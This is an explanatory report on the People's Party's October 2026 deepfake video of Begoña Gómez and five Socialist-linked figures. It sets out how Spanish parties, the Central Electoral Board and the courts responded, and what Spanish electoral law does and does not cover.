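# How Spain's parties, electoral board and courts responded to the People's Party deepfake of Begoña Gómez

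## What did the video show, and which Spanish bodies could act on it?

In October 2026, less than six weeks before a general election, the People's Party (PP) posted a video in which AI-generated likenesses of six people confess to wrongdoing. The PP is Spain's main conservative party and was then in opposition. One of the six was Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez. The others all had present or past links to his governing Socialist party (PSOE). None of the six had spoken the words in the video. It was a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles a real person, place or event and could pass as authentic.

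The Socialists complained to the Central Electoral Board (Junta Electoral Central), the body of judges and professors that supervises Spanish elections. Gómez and Leire Díez, a former party member whose likeness also appears in the video, went to the criminal courts. The board rejected the Socialists' complaint in November. On 3 December, four days after the vote, the press reported that a judge had rejected Gómez's complaint.

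### What the likenesses said

On Wednesday 21 October the PP posted the video on its own social media accounts in reply to one by Sánchez, according to Salvador (2026) in *Então sim, sou esquerdalha*, a report for the Portuguese daily Diário de Notícias. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, criticised Sánchez in Madrid that week. Milei is one of the politicians who use *zurdo*, the ordinary Spanish word for a left-handed person, as an insult for people on the left. Sánchez took up the word in a video about his pride in being a *zurdo*.

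The PP copied the staging of Sánchez's post. It changed the slogan "Zurdos y orgullosos" (lefties and proud) to "lerdos y orgullosos" (dimwits and proud), according to elDiario.es' *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP por un vídeo hecho con IA* (2026). A different slogan, "Sí, son zurdos" (yes, they are lefties), appears in *IU denuncia el uso «vergonzoso y peligroso» de la IA* (2026), an article in Mundo Obrero, the newspaper of Spain's Communist Party. The PP's post could have carried both slogans.

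In the script, the likenesses list their alleged crimes and then admit to being *zurdos* (lefties). El Español used one version of the refrain as a headline, *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) ("If taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a leftie"). The line is worded as a conditional, but the joke only works if the speaker has taken kickbacks.

The likeness of Gómez says that she has a university chair (*cátedra*) thanks to her husband, according to *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026), from the Basque public broadcaster EITB. In the Guardian's version, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), she speaks about getting a university post thanks to her husband's job. The post at Madrid's Complutense University was the co-direction of a sponsored teaching programme (which Spanish universities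 call an "extraordinary chair"), not a professorship.

The likeness of José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, the Socialist prime minister from 2004 to 2011, talks about hiding jewellery in a safe. Other lines concern paying for prostitutes and taking kickbacks. Díez's likeness hints at accusations that she worked to undermine judges and police to help the Socialists. The likeness of Montse Mínguez, a former Socialist spokeswoman, presumably talks about her partner's flats. The best clue is the title of an Antena 3 television segment, *La IA entra en campaña electoral* (2026), which goes on to mention the flats alongside Gómez's chair.

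The lines about the university post and the jewellery allude to criminal investigations that were still open when the video appeared. Both Gómez and Zapatero deny wrongdoing. The kickbacks allude to the long-running case over alleged payments for public contracts, which involves José Luis Ábalos, a former transport minister, and Santos Cerdán, the Socialists' former head of organisation.

### Six people, one video

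Reports differ on who appears, mostly because headline writers picked different names. elDiario.es led with Gómez, Zapatero and Mínguez. Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026), a text from the news agency Europa Press, adds Cerdán and Díez. Crónica Central's *El PSOE anuncia posibles acciones legales contra el PP por un vídeo* (2026) includes Ábalos but neither Díez nor Mínguez. Mundo Obrero gives the longest list, naming Gómez, Zapatero, Ábalos, Cerdán, Díez and Mínguez, "among others". There were probably no others, since Barrionuevo (2026), in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, counted six people (Gómez, Zapatero and four more), and no outlet names a seventh.

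Sources also differ on whether the PP posted one video or several. Sky TG24's *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026) refers to a series of videos in which people linked to the Socialists admit offences. The Spanish reports from the days after 21 October, which were closer to the event, describe a single video containing all the confessions. The complaints concern that single video.

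The plural is an easy mistake because the PP was posting a lot of AI material. Between 14 and 17 October, the accounts of the national party and its Madrid branch published three AI images and one AI video of Sánchez, according to *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), from the Catalan-language site Ciberpoder. In one image he blows out the candles on a cake decorated with the word "imputados" (people under formal investigation) and the number 130. In another he kisses Ábalos, who wears an orange prison jumpsuit. The 25-second video shows him pointing a gun at a zombie Ábalos and later embracing him in a wheat field. Four days before the vote, the party again used AI, this time to put Sánchez in a Morocco shirt, according to Público's *El PP vuelve a tirar de IA* (2026).

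The PP had already used Gómez's likeness in an AI video. In March 2025 the party posted "Corruption Island", a parody of a reality show with Sánchez, Gómez, Ábalos and others in swimwear on a beach. The PP took it down after the Dominican Republic, the supposed setting, complained (Dawn, *Spanish advertisement angers Dominican Republic*, 2025). The new element in October 2026 was an invented confession in a copy of Gómez's own voice.

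The Guardian reported that the video had nearly 2 million views by Friday 23 October, two days after it went up. That was not exceptional for the PP that month, as the image of the kiss had passed 2.8 million in about three days. A notice at the foot of the video, in tiny and almost transparent type, said that it was made with AI.

### The election calendar

Sánchez called the election early. He said he decided this after consulting his parents and his wife, according to Cruz Martín (2026), in *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*, a report for the public broadcaster RTVE. Organic Law 5/1985 on the general electoral system (LOREG, below "the electoral law") largely sets the dates that follow. Voting takes place on the 54th day after the official gazette publishes the decree calling the election, so a vote on Sunday 29 November implies publication on Tuesday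 6 October.

The official campaign starts on the 38th day and lasts fifteen days. It therefore runs from Friday 13 November, the date given in Qué!'s *Deepfakes en la campaña electoral del 29-N* (2026), until midnight on Friday 27 November. Nobody may campaign on Saturday 28 November, the "day of reflection".

The PP posted the video during the pre-campaign, the period between the decree calling the election and the start of the official campaign. It did so fifteen days after the decree and more than three weeks before the campaign opened. In this period, the electoral law forbids electoral advertising on posters and commercial billboards and in paid space in the press, on radio or in digital media. A free post on a party's own account does not obviously fit that list.

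### Where an objector could go

Four kinds of body could act on a video like this one, under different laws and with very different powers.

The Central Electoral Board is the quickest of the bodies that could act on the video. It often rules within days, which matters when the vote is weeks away. It has thirteen members: eight Supreme Court judges, whom the judiciary's governing council draws by lot, and five professors of law, political science or sociology, whom the parties in parliament propose. If the board finds a breach of the electoral law, it can order a party to stop and to withdraw the material, and it can impose fines. The fines are small, with a general maximum of 1,000 euros for private persons and 3,000 for public officials. The board cannot convict anyone or award damages. A party that loses there can appeal to the Supreme Court.

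An investigating judge first decides whether the facts, as described, could amount to a crime. If they plainly could not, the judge refuses to admit the case (*inadmisión*), and there is no investigation or trial. If they could, the judge opens an investigation and, for offences committed online, can order the content taken down provisionally as one of the first steps. Punishment comes only after a trial before a different judge or court, which can also award compensation.

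A civil court can act even if no crime was committed. Organic Law 1/1982 lets people sue over unlawful intrusions on their constitutional rights to honour, privacy and their own image, meaning control over the use of their likeness. The court can order the defendant to stop, to pay damages and, where honour is at stake, to publish the judgment. Once the claimant proves the intrusion, the law presumes harm. An ordinary civil case will outlast any election campaign, but the claimant can ask for an interim order.

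A recognisable face or voice is personal data, so a person depicted can also complain to Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), which can fine a party and order it to erase material. Spain has set up a newer agency, AESIA, to supervise AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required those who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. But the Spanish bill that was to set the penalties lapsed when parliament was dissolved for the election, as Ciberpoder pointed out.

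### Three kinds of filing

Press reports on the case confuse different legal terms. RTVE's page on Gómez's filing uses *denuncia* in the headline and *demanda* a line below, and abroad, InternetUA's *Дружина прем'єра Іспанії подала до суду на опозицію за використання дипфейку* (2026) describes the filing as a lawsuit.

Gómez filed a criminal complaint (*denuncia*) over the impersonation of her image. A *denuncia* reports a possible offence to the police, prosecutors or a judge. Anyone can make one without a lawyer, and doing so does not make them a party to the case or require them to prove anything.

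A *querella*, here a private prosecution, requires a formal document, signed by a lawyer, in which a person sets out the facts and the alleged offences and asks to be a party to the proceedings. A party can propose evidence, request measures and take part in the trial. Some offences can be prosecuted only this way. Spanish law punishes *calumnia*, a false accusation of a crime, only if the offended person brings a private prosecution, normally after an attempt at conciliation. That is probably why Díez chose a *querella*. She accused the PP of *calumnia* with publicity, an offence against moral integrity and digital identity theft, according to El Plural's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por utilizar su identidad* (2026), and she wanted the video taken down at once.

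A *demanda* is a civil claim, which starts a lawsuit between two parties and cannot end in a criminal penalty. A refusal to admit a criminal complaint does not decide the civil claim, because a video can infringe someone's honour or image without being a crime.

### Timeline

- 6 October 2026: the decree calling the election takes effect and the pre-campaign begins.
- 21 October: the PP posts the video.
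- 22 October: the Socialists announce that they are considering legal action.
- 23 October: Díez files a private prosecution against the PP.
- 28 October: Sánchez confirms that Gómez has filed a criminal complaint.
- 13 November: the official campaign opens.
- November: the Central Electoral Board rejects the Socialists' complaint.
- 29 November: Spain votes.
- 3 December: the press reports that a judge has refused to admit Gómez's complaint.

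## How did the parties and the government respond?

The PP defended the video from the start. On Thursday 22 October, the day after it was published, the party's national spokesman, Borja Sémper, praised its "originality", according to *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE con confesiones fabricadas* (Barrionuevo, 2026). Sémper was third on the candidate list headed by the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo. The Socialists called the video "lamentable" (deplorable) and said they were considering legal action.

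The video led to two disputes in the days that followed. The first was about whether it could make people believe that Gómez and the others had really confessed. The second was about whether it was tasteful and fair, and would have arisen even if the video fooled nobody. United Left (Izquierda Unida), a party to the left of the Socialists, raised both objections when it called the PP's use of AI "shameful and dangerous", in the words of Mundo Obrero's headline.

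### The PP's defence

The PP claimed a right to satire, El Español reported on 22 October. The party said its target was Sánchez's "hypocrisy", according to El Plural's *El PP traspasa todos los límites al suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026). The refrain linked his new slogan to the corruption investigations into people close to him.

Sémper also responded to the accusation of deception. He told reporters that if there had been "malicious intent" to pass the characters off as real, "then we'd have a problem", but that everyone could see the party was using digital tools to expose hypocrisy. Bot Mutiny's *Spain PP Deepfake Ad Draws Legal Complaint* (2026) relays these remarks from the Guardian.

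Ester Muñoz, who coordinated the PP's campaign, was more combative. She told the television channel Antena 3 that the Socialists should do whatever they saw fit. She said they were used to doing as they pleased on social media and were now surprised that the PP was playing "with the same weapons".

Sémper praised the video as something new, which is hard to reconcile with Muñoz's defence that it was more of what the Socialists already did. Muñoz's argument is the weaker of the two, because in the remarks that Salvador quotes, she names no Socialist post that put invented words into an opponent's mouth. In the video that the PP was answering, Sánchez was speaking for himself when he took up an insult.

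The PP changed its response on 28 October, when Sánchez revealed that his wife had filed a criminal complaint. The party replied, "Has the PSOE reported Leire Díez yet?" (Zahinos González, 2026, *El PP de Feijóo responde a la denuncia de Begoña Gómez*). It presumably meant that the Socialists should pursue Díez over the accusations the video hints at, rather than pursue a parody.

This works as a campaign line because it moves the conversation from the video back to the scandals, but it is irrelevant to whether a party may clone someone's voice. It was also odd to name Díez, who had gone to court against the PP over the same video five days earlier.

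### The objections from the government and the left

The Socialist party responded more slowly than the people depicted. Díez had already filed her complaint by 24 October, when the party was still considering one, according to El Plural's *El PP lleva los ‘deepfakes’ a la campaña y abre una batalla* (2026). The party eventually went to the Central Electoral Board.

Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, told the public broadcaster TVE that the video was "a colossal lie" and that it seemed intolerable for a party to spread it on official accounts. He said people who are not used to AI could very easily confuse it with reality.

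On the podcast *Keep it cutre*, published on 28 October, Sánchez called the PP's use of AI "descarnada e irresponsable" (roughly, bare-faced and irresponsible), EITB reported. He also blamed Feijóo personally for "validating" the video and accused the PP of using "harassers' techniques", according to El Español's *Begoña Gómez denuncia al PP por suplantar su imagen en el vídeo* (2026).

The charge against Feijóo is fair, whether or not he saw the video beforehand. The party posted it on its official accounts, his spokesman and campaign coordinator both defended it in public, and nobody in the PP blamed it on a junior staffer.

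Newspapers divided much as the parties did. Crónica Central, a site that compares headlines from the left, centre and right, marked the story "high polarisation". The left-wing elDiario.es wrote about stolen identities. The right-wing OK Diario wrote that the Socialists were threatening the PP over a video in which Gómez, Ábalos and Cerdán "boast" of being lefties. La Vanguardia, which the site places in the centre, reported that the PP had used AI to show Socialists and former Socialists admitting crimes.

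### Vox and the question of new rules

The coverage centred on the two large parties. Vox, the far-right party whose support the PP expected to need after the election, was in a poor position to object because, as Salvador noted, it also uses AI in its own messages. That same month its leader, Santiago Abascal, shared a picture of half-naked elderly people in Paris that fact-checkers identified as AI-made, according to a headline on Crónica Central. The picture could pass for a news photograph, which is a more ordinary kind of deception than a staged confession.

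In remarks quoted by the press, neither López nor Sánchez proposed a ban on deepfakes in campaigns, and neither side offered the other a pact to stop using them. A new law was hardly possible before the vote because parliament had been dissolved. The parties could have signed a pact without parliament, but the PP would have had to concede that it had done something wrong, and the Socialists would have had to drop a useful grievance in the middle of a campaign. Abroad, InternetUA reported the story alongside a Danish plan to ban sharing realistic deepfakes of people's faces and voices without their consent.

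### Could viewers have taken it for real?

Sémper and López were guessing about different viewers, Sémper about "everyone" and López about people who are not used to AI. Neither offered evidence, such as a survey of people who had seen the clip.

Several facts support Sémper's guess. The PP posted the video under its own name. Six people confess one after another with the same refrain, in a setting copied from a video that Sánchez had just published, and real politicians do not behave this way. Íñigo Navarro, a former dean of law at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, told El País that "everyone knows those people didn't say those things". That is probably true of nearly anyone who follows Spanish politics and watched the whole video on the PP's account.

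However, anyone could cut out the few seconds with Gómez and forward them by WhatsApp. The recipient would see her face and hear her voice delivering the line about her chair, without the PP's name or the other five confessions. Only the faint notice at the bottom of the picture would show that the clip was fake.

This is the weakest point in the PP's defence, because if everybody could tell that the confessions were fake, a legible notice would not have spoiled the joke.

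Sémper also changed the question by making it depend on malicious intent. López was talking about the effect on viewers, and a party can mislead people without intending to. The notice counts in the PP's favour on intent, since a party that wanted voters to believe the confessions would be unlikely to add one. Many American campaigns gave no such notice. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, identified more than 200 AI-generated ads before the November midterms, and its co-director Erika Franklin Fowler said much of the AI use came with no disclaimer.

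López was probably right that the video would fool some people, but "a colossal lie" goes too far for a labelled parody on a party's own account. José Javier Olivas, who studies populism and conspiracy theories at Spain's National University for Distance Education, called the video a "red line" and said that using people's images to put words in their mouths "qualifies for disinformation". By that standard, a lot of older satire would also count as disinformation, because impressionists have always put words in politicians' mouths. A cloned face and voice are different because the audience can't see an impressionist and has to rely on the context and the label to recognise the parody.

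### Was it fair play?

Some of the objections would remain even if every viewer had understood the joke. Gómez's lawyer said that the sole purpose of making her say things she never would was to humiliate her, according to InternetUA, citing the radio network Cadena SER. A video can humiliate a person even when the audience knows the scene is invented. Juan Antonio Lascuraín, a professor of criminal law at the Autonomous University of Madrid, also distinguished whether such a video is legal from whether it is "appropriate, exemplary or ethically and politically correct".

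The PP answered that the video exposed the prime minister's hypocrisy. An opposition party is entitled to set a leader's slogans beside the scandals around him, but the PP could have done that with court documents, news footage or an actor. The invented confession adds an admission of guilt that those would not, even from Gómez and Zapatero, who deny any guilt.

Gómez is the hardest of the six for the PP to justify including. She held no elected office, and in May 2026 EITB had reported that the Civil Guard's main investigative unit, the UCO, had found that her university chair was created according to the rules. That finding does not settle whether her marriage helped her get the post, as her likeness says it did, but it means the PP was presenting a disputed claim as a confession.

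Sánchez overreached in turn. According to InternetUA, he compared the PP's tactic to that of people who harass minors, and said the party should be fighting this. He may have been thinking of the fake nude pictures that schoolboys have made of their classmates. Both those pictures and the PP's deepfake copy a person's likeness without consent, which is reason enough to object, but the pictures are sexual and their victims are children, while the PP was mocking adults over matters of public interest.

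### The beach video of March 2025

The PP had backed down in a similar row before, over its beach parody "La isla de las corrupciones" (Corruption Island). It posted the video on a Wednesday, and the Dominican foreign ministry condemned it the next day, according to Reuters. The PP apologised and deleted the video that night, according to Spain in English's *Opposition party's 'Corruption Island' video angers Dominican Republic*.

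The Dominican government objected to the use of its map and flag alongside the words "lust", "ambition" and "lies" in a Spanish domestic dispute, not to the treatment of Gómez or Sánchez. Sánchez apologised to the Dominican people for a "shameful video" and said that those who published it would "have to answer for it". His foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, accused the PP of copying the far right's methods, with "insults, slander and the use of artificial intelligence".

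The Socialists made much the same complaints in 2025 as in 2026. But in 2025 a friendly foreign government also complained, and the PP had little to gain from a fight with it. In October 2026 the only objections came from opponents the PP was trying to beat.

Sources in the PP's national leadership said they would not stop using "any tool to fight the government", according to Ara's *Sánchez in a swimsuit or Errejón on 8-M*. They were pleased with the beach video because the fuss had given it more exposure. The PP made another AI video that weekend, for International Women's Day, and set up a team to work only with AI.

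The PP leadership told Ara that the aim was to reach young people. In a January 2025 survey by the state polling institute, Vox led among 18- to 24-year-olds with 22.9%, while the PP's strongest age group was 55 to 64. Xavier Tomàs, a political communication consultant, thought the beach video had made "noise" but had not persuaded the people it was meant for.

Muñoz may have been relaxed about a complaint because the party believed that rows bring viewers. However, the viewing figures do not show that the row helped. The image of Sánchez kissing Ábalos, which prompted no announcement of legal action, spread at much the same rate as the confession video.

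### What the PP did next

There is no sign that the PP withdrew the October video or made the notice easier to read. Five days after Díez demanded the video's removal, the party answered Gómez's complaint with irony, Cruz Martín reported.

The party continued to use the technique, putting Sánchez in a Morocco football shirt with AI. The summary of the article in Público joked that whenever reality spoils a video for the PP, the party corrects it with an AI tool, which suggests that the PP had altered a real scene. If so, the shirt raises a more serious question of deception than the confessions did, because politicians often wear football shirts, whereas few people will believe that six Socialists and ex-Socialists lined up to confess to the same refrain.

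## Why did the Central Electoral Board reject the Socialists' complaint?

The Central Electoral Board found that the video did not breach the principle of transparency that parties must observe. It therefore saw no reason to grant the Socialists' request to send the recording to prosecutors, according to Aduriz's elDiario.es report *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado por pedir el voto* (2026). News of the decision came out on the evening of Thursday 19 November, the day of a televised debate between Sánchez and Feijóo. By then the video had been online for 29 days, and the vote was ten days away.

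The board's decision fits the electoral law as it stood. That law has detailed rules on when parties may campaign, what they may pay for and how public officials must behave, but very little on whether a party's posts are true and nothing specific to AI.

### One complaint, one ruling

The Socialists filed their complaint between 24 October, when El Plural reported that they were still considering it, and 19 November. Press reports describe the outcome in conflicting legal terms, as if there had been several proceedings. According to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026), the board dismissed (*desestimó*) a complaint (*denuncia*). El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026) reports in its headline that the board rejected an appeal (*recurso*), but in the line below that it refused to admit a complaint.

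The Socialists' filing was probably a complaint rather than an appeal, which would require an earlier ruling by a lower board. Spain has electoral boards for each province and for smaller districts, and a party that loses before one of them has 24 hours to appeal to the board above, which must answer within five days. This complaint concerned a national party's own accounts in a nationwide election, so the Central Electoral Board was the natural place to start. Journalists also used *denuncia* (complaint) and *recurso* (appeal) interchangeably that evening. Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral Central archiva la denuncia de Vox* (2026), about an edited television interview with Vox's leader, has *denuncia* in the headline and *recurso* in the text.

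The board judged the substance of the complaint and found no breach of transparency, so "dismissed" is more accurate than "refused to admit". El Plural may have written "refused to admit" because the same sentence covered three complaints by Vox against the public broadcaster RTVE, which the board did refuse to admit.

Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) is dated 17 November, but it combines the board's ruling with an account of a Madrid court's summons to the PP over Leire Díez's claim, and the site updated it on 19 November. elDiario.es, El Español and El Plural all reported the ruling within about forty minutes of each other on the evening of the 19th, so there was almost certainly only one decision.

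The board found no electoral breach, but it has no power to decide whether the PP infringed anyone's honour or right to their own image. An OK Diario headline listed in the same entry, in which the board "avala" (endorses) the video, therefore overstates the decision.

### What "transparency" probably meant

The PP presumably gave the board the same satire defence it had given reporters. The board based its answer on transparency, which appears in the electoral law in two ways. Article 8 makes the electoral boards responsible for guaranteeing a transparent and objective election. Article 58 bis requires parties to label some kinds of digital propaganda prominently as electoral. Aduriz describes transparency as a principle that applies to parties, which fits article 58 bis better.

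If the board had that article in mind, it was asking whether voters could tell that a party was behind the message. They easily could, since the PP posted the video under its own name. But the minister Óscar López had asked whether viewers could tell that the confessions were fake.

The board may instead have relied on the notice at the bottom of the video, since the EU's requirement to label deepfakes is also a transparency rule. That would be a weaker reason, because the notice was tiny and hard to read.

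El País called AI a "novedoso instrumento" (novel instrument) in a headline that Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra un vídeo* (2026) reproduces. The quotation marks suggest that the words are the board's. If so, the board probably had no earlier AI case of its own to follow, and it did not think that using AI was unlawful in itself. The headline also describes the video as being about Sánchez, who is not one of the six people in it. But El Español names Díez, Cerdán, Gómez and Ábalos, so the board was ruling on the confession video, not one of the PP's AI clips of the prime minister.

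### What parties may not do before the campaign

Article 50 of the electoral law defines an electoral campaign as the lawful activities by candidates and parties to win votes. Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything a party does in an election year. The law therefore doesn't stop parties from speaking before the official campaign. Article 53 protects parties' work in their constitutional role and specifically mentions freedom of expression.

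The same article also bans advertising before the campaign. For the press, radio and digital media, the ban covers "inserciones" (insertions), which normally means paid space, so a free post on the party's own account falls outside it. The Socialists would have had a strong case if the PP had paid a platform to promote the video in October.

The board has added detail through instructions, which bind the lower boards. UNED's *Digitalizacion desinformacion noticias falsas y garantias del derecho de participacion politica* (2025), a set of teaching slides from Spain's distance-learning university, lists a 2007 instruction on electronic communication as a tool of electoral propaganda and a 2011 instruction on article 53. Both are more than ten years older than the tools that can clone a voice from a short recording.

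In practice, the board's main test before the campaign is whether somebody has asked for votes. On 22 October it reminded Borja Sémper, who had asked for votes in a radio interview, that he could not do so in the pre-campaign, but it opened no proceedings against him, according to RTVC's *La Junta Electoral recuerda a Sémper* (2026). On 19 November it opened proceedings against Miguel Tellado, the PP's secretary-general, for asking for votes on television before the campaign, and he could be fined. Yet it cleared Vox's leader, Santiago Abascal, of the same thing, according to a headline from El Independiente in Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral Central abre expediente a Miguel Tellado* (2026).

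The PP had lost a complaint of its own two weeks earlier, about a video of Sánchez running with the minister Carlos Cuerpo. The board rejected the complaint on 5 November because it found no electoral propaganda, no use of public resources and no express request for votes, according to The Objective's *La Junta Electoral rechaza la denuncia del PP por el vídeo* (2026).

The confession video mostly satisfies the same criteria. The PP was in opposition nationally and posted the video on party accounts, so there is no obvious use of public resources. The lines quoted in the press include no request for votes. The video was arguably propaganda, since a party that mocks the prime minister five weeks before an election presumably wants to win votes. But article 53 bans propaganda only through particular channels, and the PP's own account is not one of them. None of these criteria concerns truth,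 so the answer would have been the same if the confession had been genuine.

The board's treatment of Tellado looks odd beside its treatment of the video. A politician who says "vote for us" a few days early causes little harm, because every viewer knows that he wants their vote, but an invented confession can do much more damage. The board was following the law's priorities, which date from a time when the main worry was that rich parties would start advertising early.

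### Article 58 bis and digital propaganda

The electoral law had no article devoted to new technologies until parliament added article 58 bis through a data protection law of December 2018, in time for the 2019 elections. Article 53 already mentioned digital media, so the claim in the UNED slides that the law made no reference to new technologies until 2019 is slightly too strong.

The article is mostly about voters' data. Its first paragraph, which the Constitutional Court struck down in May 2019, let parties collect information on people's political opinions. The second lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources for political activities during an election. The remaining paragraphs cover propaganda that parties send electronically or through messaging services, or pay to place on social media. Parties must label this material prominently as electoral and give recipients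 a simple, free way to refuse it.

The Socialists would have struggled to rely on this article. It covers sending propaganda to people and buying advertising space, and the PP did neither when it posted the video on its own accounts. A lawyer could argue that posting to followers is a form of electronic sending, but the right to refuse makes more sense for messages that arrive in somebody's inbox. Even if the article did apply, it requires a party to disclose only that the material is electoral, so a correctly labelled video could still show Begoña Gómez saying things she never said.

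The article does not help the PP much either. Its second paragraph lets parties use public data, but parliament was writing about how parties find and reach voters. Even if a party claimed that this permission covers faces and voices from public recordings, it would be a poor basis for using them to invent a confession.

### Where the electoral law does deal with falsehood

The electoral law deals with false statements in a few places, most clearly in its rules on opinion polls. Article 69 requires the Central Electoral Board to ensure that published polls contain no falsifications or deliberate omissions or changes. Fines for breaking the polling rules run from 3,000 to 30,000 euros, far above the general scale. Parliament could have given the board power over other false content too, but it did so only for polls.

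Article 68 lets candidates and party leaders demand a correction when a media outlet publishes facts about them that they consider inaccurate and harmful. The courts, not the board, handle these disputes, and a judge must hear them within four days of the request. It's also doubtful whether a party's social media account counts as a media outlet, and Gómez was neither a candidate nor a party leader.

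Article 148 raises the penalties for *calumnia* and *injuria* (seriously insulting someone) committed during the electoral campaign and in connection with it. Whether this covers a video from the pre-campaign is also for a criminal court to decide. The court would probably read "campaign" narrowly and exclude the video, although the Socialists could have pointed out that it was still causing harm after 13 November if it was still online.

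None of these articles contained a rule that the board could apply to invented speech in a party's own post, and article 153 only lets the board fine people for breaking a mandatory rule of the electoral law. The Spanish Constitution also forbids punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The board could have issued an instruction explaining how it reads article 58 bis, which would have been useful before an election in which people expected AI material, but an instruction could not have created a new offence.

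### What a win would have brought

The press reported only one specific request from the Socialists, the referral to prosecutors. A fine would have achieved almost nothing. If the PP had paid the 1,000-euro maximum for private individuals, the fine would have come to a twentieth of a cent for each of the video's first two million views.

The board's orders can have much more effect than its fines. In March 2019 it ordered Quim Torra, then president of Catalonia, to remove separatist symbols from public buildings before a general election. When he did not comply in time, the courts convicted him of disobedience, and he lost his office in 2020. An order to take down the video would have put similar pressure on the PP. By 19 November, though, most people who were going to see it on the party's accounts had probably already seen it, and the board could not have removed copies from private chats.

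A referral to prosecutors would not have penalised the PP directly, but it could have led to a criminal investigation during the campaign. It would also have given the Socialists a headline about the PP and prosecutors in a campaign otherwise full of headlines about their own people in court. The legal basis was less promising, because prosecutors would have needed an offence other than *calumnia*. *Calumnia* best fits an invented confession to a crime, but it requires a private prosecution.

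### How the board treated other complaints

The board was willing to act in other cases. On 23 November, four days after the ruling on the video, it opened proceedings against two ministers, Félix Bolaños and Pablo Bustinduy, and the television journalist Silvia Intxaurrondo, according to Telecinco's *La Junta Electoral abre expedientes sancionadores a Félix Bolaños, Pablo Bustinduy* (2026). The law explicitly requires ministers and journalists at the public broadcaster to be neutral during elections, but opposition parties have no such duty.

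A case reported after the vote is harder to reconcile with the ruling on the PP. Vox complained about "Te cedo mi voto" (I give you my vote), a campaign in which citizens vote on behalf of immigrants who have no right to do so. The board ordered the campaign to stop because it was "contrary to the purity of the process", according to El Salto's *La Junta Electoral Central ordena cesar “Te cedo mi voto”* (2026). In 2021 the board had looked at the same campaign and closed the case. This time it also sent the matter to prosecutors, according to Díaz-Merry (2026) in *Elecciones generales 2026*, a fact-check for RTVE. It had refused to do so over the PP's video.

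The Socialists could fairly ask why the board found a broad principle like purity sufficient in one case but not in the other. A commitment to clean elections should at least rule out inventing confessions by people close to an opponent. The board's change of mind since 2021 also suggests that it has some freedom in interpreting the law.

"Te cedo mi voto" still differs from the PP's video because it concerns how people cast their ballots, and the law treats voting as a personal right that a citizen cannot hand over. The video tried to influence voters' choices, as all campaign material does. A board that used "purity" to regulate persuasion would soon be deciding which arguments are fair. The board also showed similar restraint when the PP complained about the running video, so the deepfake ruling was not a special favour to the PP.

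### Should an electoral board judge what is true?

The main argument for giving the board more power is that it could act sooner than the courts. A court might take two years to rule that a video was unlawful, and by then voters cannot change their votes. The board already sits during elections and has to watch for falsified polls. The lapsed AI bill would also have given it a role in supervising AI.

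However, the board would need a deadline as well as a new power, because it took up to 26 days to decide this complaint, depending on when the Socialists filed it.

The first argument against the board acting is that the Constitution lets only a court order the seizure of publications, recordings and other media, and the board is not a court, although it has judges on it. Torra could not rely on this rule because the board was telling a public authority to stay neutral, whereas a party publishing its own views has a much stronger claim to free speech. Spanish courts have also been reluctant to judge whether such speech is accurate. In 2021 Madrid's provincial court refused to act against a Vox election poster about the cost of caring for unaccompanied migrant children, considering it political speech whether or not the figures were true.

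Another problem is that the public might not trust the board to judge what is true. *La mayoría conservadora de la Junta Electoral Central impuso el expediente sancionador* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the board voted seven to five to open the proceedings against Intxaurrondo, although its own lawyers had recommended a warning, and attributes the decision to the board's conservative majority. If members divide like that over a journalist's neutrality, they would probably also divide over whether Gómez owed her university post to her husband, and many voters would then see the ruling as partisan.

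Parties would also invoke a general ban on falsehood constantly. They already complain to the board about jogging videos and edited interviews, and under such a ban they could challenge every disputed figure in every speech. The board would then spend the campaign checking facts and deciding whether to impose fines.

These objections are strong against giving the board a general power to judge whether claims are true, but much weaker against a rule on fabricated speech. The board could apply such a rule without deciding how Gómez got her post. It would only have to decide whether she spoke the words in the video, and nobody disputes that she did not.

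Brazil took this route in February 2024, when its Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. Candidates who break the ban can lose their candidacy or seat. But a ban based on technique also covers parody that fools nobody. Spain could allow clearly labelled parody, though the board would then have to decide how clear a label must be, which is still easier than deciding whether a political claim is true.

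France's approach would have been less useful here. Since 2018 a French judge can order the removal of false claims within 48 hours in the three months before a national vote. The claims must be manifestly false, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. In 2019 a Paris court refused to act against a tweet by the interior minister, partly because nobody had used automated accounts to spread it. A French court would probably have refused to act against the PP's video for the same reason, because it spread from the party's official accounts.

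### An appeal to the Supreme Court

The Socialists could challenge the ruling before the Supreme Court's administrative chamber. The ordinary deadline is two months from the day the party receives the decision, which would fall in the second half of January 2027. A faster procedure for breaches of fundamental rights has a deadline of ten working days. The party could also ask for an urgent interim order, which the court must consider within two days. Only that request could plausibly have produced a result before 29 November.

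There is no sign that the Socialists appealed. Case law on other supervisory bodies would have made an appeal difficult. The Supreme Court has generally held that a person who reports misconduct can insist on a proper examination of the complaint, but has no right to have someone else punished. The board had examined the complaint and given a reason for rejecting it. The Socialists could have argued that they had a stronger interest than an ordinary complainant because they were competing against the PP and the video was meant to cost them votes.

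With the election over, an appeal could no longer affect the campaign. Its main value would be a Supreme Court ruling on whether current electoral law applies when a party invents an opponent's words.

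## Why did a judge refuse Begoña Gómez's criminal complaint?

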